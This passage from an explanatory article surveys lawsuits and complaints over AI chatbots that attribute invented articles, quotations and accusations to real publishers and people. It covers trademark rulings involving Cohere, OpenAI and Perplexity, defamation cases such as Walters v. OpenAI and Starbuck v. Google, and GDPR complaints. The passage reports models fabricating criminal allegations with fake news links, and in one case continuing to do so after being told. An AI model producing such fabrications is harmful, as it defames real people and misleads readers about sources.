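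Cohere argued that confusion was unlikely and pointed out that the publishers had not identified a single confused reader. The publishers also hadn't worked through the eight factors that federal courts in New York normally consider, such as how similar two trademarks are. McMahon held that they didn't need to go through the factors, because the names in Command's answers were indistinguishable from their own. The publishers said readers could not easily tell that the text was false. Publishers had also announced licensing deals with other AI companies, so a reader might assume that Cohere had one too. The Northwestern University study gives this argument some support, because its readers looked for familiar outlets but often didn't click their links.

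*Nominative fair use* allows a company to use another company's name when it needs the name to describe what it does. A garage, for example, can advertise that it repairs Volkswagens. Cohere argued that it had used the publishers' names only to identify the articles people requested. The publishers replied that, by this logic, any company could use Chanel's name to identify handbags Chanel hadn't made. McMahon agreed with the publishers, because the doctrine doesn't allow a company to credit its own goods to someone else.

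The handbag comparison works well for a false link, because the Guardian's name above an invented article misidentifies its source, as Chanel's name does on a counterfeit bag. A counterfeiter decides to use Chanel's name, whereas Command's user may have supplied the publisher's name in the request. This difference is less important because a trademark owner doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to deceive anyone.

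Cohere also argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as a model's answers. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court limited claims against companies that present someone else's content as their own. McMahon found that this limit did not cover the publishers' claim that Cohere had presented its own content as theirs.

In the heading of her section on fair use, she wrote that the doctrine "does not apply", but in the text she wrote that she doubted it applied and would not decide the question yet. Cohere can raise all three defences again when there is evidence to test. For example, it could try to show that its business customers rarely request news articles with retrieval off, or that they don't believe the articles are real.

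The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Cited and Indicted*, called the refusal to dismiss the trademark claims the most novel aspect of the case.

### Dilution claims against OpenAI

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) let a trademark dilution claim proceed in April 2025. The New York Daily News, Chicago Tribune, Mercury News and Denver Post alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had harmed their names by attaching them to inaccurate text. OpenAI argued only that the complaint did not show the names to be famous. Judge Sidney Stein disagreed because each paper was over a century old and had won Pulitzer Prizes, and they had readers in all 50 states. He did not have to decide whether false attributions had damaged the papers' reputations.

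In the same ruling, Stein dismissed a different claim by The New York Times, that OpenAI and Microsoft had unfairly taken recommendations from Wirecutter, the newspaper's product review site. One reason was that the answers had correctly credited Wirecutter, so they had not passed the recommendations off as the companies' own.

Ziff Davis, which owns technology and lifestyle sites, had more difficulty establishing that its trademarks were famous. Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, allowed its dilution claim for only one of seven trademarks, Mashable. Mashable had about 12.9 million visitors a month, but some of the sites whose trademarks failed had more, up to 23.9 million. The result depended heavily on how Ziff Davis had written its complaint. Ziff Davis stated in it that Mashable had built its reputation under its trademark, but for the other six it stated only that the publications were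 well known.

A trademark dilution claim requires nationwide fame, which a local newspaper or specialist journal does not have. Infringement has no such requirement, so it is the more useful claim for small publishers.

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI in 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they allege that ChatGPT attributes invented text to them and omits parts of their content while appearing to reproduce it in full. If a court accepted the second argument, trademark law could cover some altered quotations as well as invented ones. In its response, as reported by The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI defended how it trains its models but did not address the false attribution claims.

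Reed Smith points out that these claims don't depend on copying, so they could succeed even if OpenAI had every right to train on the text. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. A ruling for OpenAI wouldn't settle whether it can attach a publisher's name to text the publisher did not write.

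### Perplexity's arguments for dismissal

Several publishers have made similar claims against Perplexity. Britannica (2025) alleged in September 2025 that the company displayed made-up text alongside its trademarks and Merriam-Webster's. That November, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss one claim, about copyright in its answers, according to Law360's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. The owners of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post sued Perplexity in 2024. In August 2025 they won a ruling on whether a New York court could hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can’t Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025).

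Perplexity challenged The New York Times's trademark claims directly in April 2026. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motions to Dismiss* (2026) makes three main arguments:

- The Times gave only two examples of invented content, and neither used the newspaper's own name. In one, Perplexity allegedly claimed that Wirecutter had praised a product. In the other, it allegedly credited false content to The Athletic, the company's sports site. Where the name of The New York Times did appear, it was a small link to a real source, which Perplexity considers nominative fair use.
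- The Times did not allege that Perplexity used its trademarks in advertising. Perplexity argues that this distinguishes the case from Cohere's.
- Wirecutter and The Athletic are not household names like Nike or Coca-Cola, so they can't bring dilution claims. The Times had cited Wirecutter's 3.3 million email subscribers and The Athletic's roughly 12 million subscribers.

The first argument correctly identifies a gap in the evidence for the newspaper's own name, but the infringement claims of Wirecutter and The Athletic still have one example each. The second argument is weaker because the advertising in Cohere's case was a free trial whose answers contained the publishers' names, and Perplexity also has a free service whose users can upgrade to paid plans. In its complaint, the Times would still have to connect that service to its trademarks.

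CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026. CNN's only example of invented or garbled content was Perplexity's answer to a request for quotes by Mikel Arteta, manager of the football club Arsenal. The answer credited nonsensical statements to CNN. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Complaint* (2026), Perplexity calls this a technical malfunction and argues that no reasonable user would think CNN had claimed that Arteta said such things. The answer also included a warning that the quotes appeared garbled and advice against concluding that CNN was incompetent.

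This defence is reasonable when an answer is obviously wrong, but it offers little protection for a fluent invention with no warning, such as the untraceable quotations in Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham strike. A publisher would have a stronger case than CNN's if an invention like that were credited to its own reporting.

Both cases are before the same judge, Loretta Preska. The Times and the Chicago Tribune opposed Perplexity's motion in May 2026, according to Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025). Perplexity's brief against CNN, filed that August, cites no decision on the earlier motion, so Preska had probably not ruled by then. The brief also doesn't cite the Cohere ruling.

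### Invented news reports and defamation

In October 2025 Marsha Blackburn, a United States senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google's chief executive to complain about the company's Gemma model. Asked whether she had ever been accused of rape, Gemma generated an invented allegation of sexual misconduct and links to supposed news articles about it. Blackburn wrote that the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. The allegation was also set during a 1987 state senate campaign, though she ran in 1998.

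Blackburn called the answer defamation. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, and said it had not intended the model for factual questions from consumers. Her complaint was a letter, not a lawsuit, so no court ruled on whether Google was liable. The false accusation against Turley in 2023 was similar in form to Gemma's answer.

A court ruled in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit that a gun rights group had filed. ChatGPT falsely told him that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling the group's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it.

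In May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he provided, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl had not believed the accusation.
- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. The court also considered him a public figure, and he had no evidence of actual malice.
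- **Harm.** Walters conceded that the answer had caused him no actual loss.

A disclaimer may not protect an AI company in other cases, because the court considered the warnings together with what one sceptical journalist knew and did. A reader who receives an accusation with several links to well-known newspapers may have much more reason to believe it. The decision also came from a state trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

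Fault is a more general obstacle, because a model usually generates a false statement before anyone at the company knows about it, though the company does know once the person complains. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025, alleging that its models had falsely accused him of crimes and credited the accusations to made-up articles from real news outlets. He also alleges that the models kept producing false statements after he told Google. If he proved this, he would have better evidence of fault than Walters had.

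Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for content that other people supply. Whether AI companies can use it as a defense is also unsettled, but the defense seems weak for an invented article, since no one else wrote it.

### Data protection in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. People can use this right without showing that an error damaged their reputation.

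The Austrian privacy group noyb has used these rules against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI said it could not correct the answer. In March 2025 it filed a complaint in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The answer also included correct details about his family and home town. In noyb's view, a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes doesn't satisfy the duty of accuracy.

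The same argument could apply to an invented source, though neither complaint was specifically about one. A false quotation or reference is inaccurate information about what a named person said or wrote. Newspapers can't make this argument on their own behalf because the GDPR protects living people, not companies.

### Which false attributions the law can reach

The table applies the American rules to several kinds of false attribution. It is a general guide, since courts have decided few of these questions.

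| False attribution | Trademark | Defamation |
|---|---|---|
| Invented article under a newspaper's name | Good fit for the newspaper | Possible if the article damages the newspaper's reputation |
| Invented accusation credited to a newspaper | Good fit for the newspaper | Good fit for the accused person, who must prove fault |
| Invented quotation that makes the speaker look bad | Usually no claim | Possible for the speaker |
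| Harmless invented quotation from a private scholar | Usually no claim | No claim |

A quotation can defame the person who supposedly said it. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over quotations in which he appeared to boast. The Supreme Court held that changing someone's words isn't enough to prove a knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. Many altered quotations would fail that test, such as Perplexity's rewording of Sharon Graham's remark about pay cuts, which kept roughly the same meaning.

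A private scholar has fewer options. She usually doesn't sell anything under her name that a reader might confuse with a chatbot's answer. Celebrities can sometimes sue over a false endorsement, but an invented remark about medieval trade doesn't endorse a product. If the remark is sensible, it doesn't harm her reputation either. Most invented references in scientific papers probably leave the people they name in the same position, since they seldom cause one person enough damage to justify a lawsuit.

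False attributions in private answers are also hard to discover. Reed Smith advises companies to run regular test prompts to see how AI tools use their names, and the publishers in Cohere's case had investigators. A scholar is more likely to hear about a false attribution from someone else, as Turley and Crawford did.
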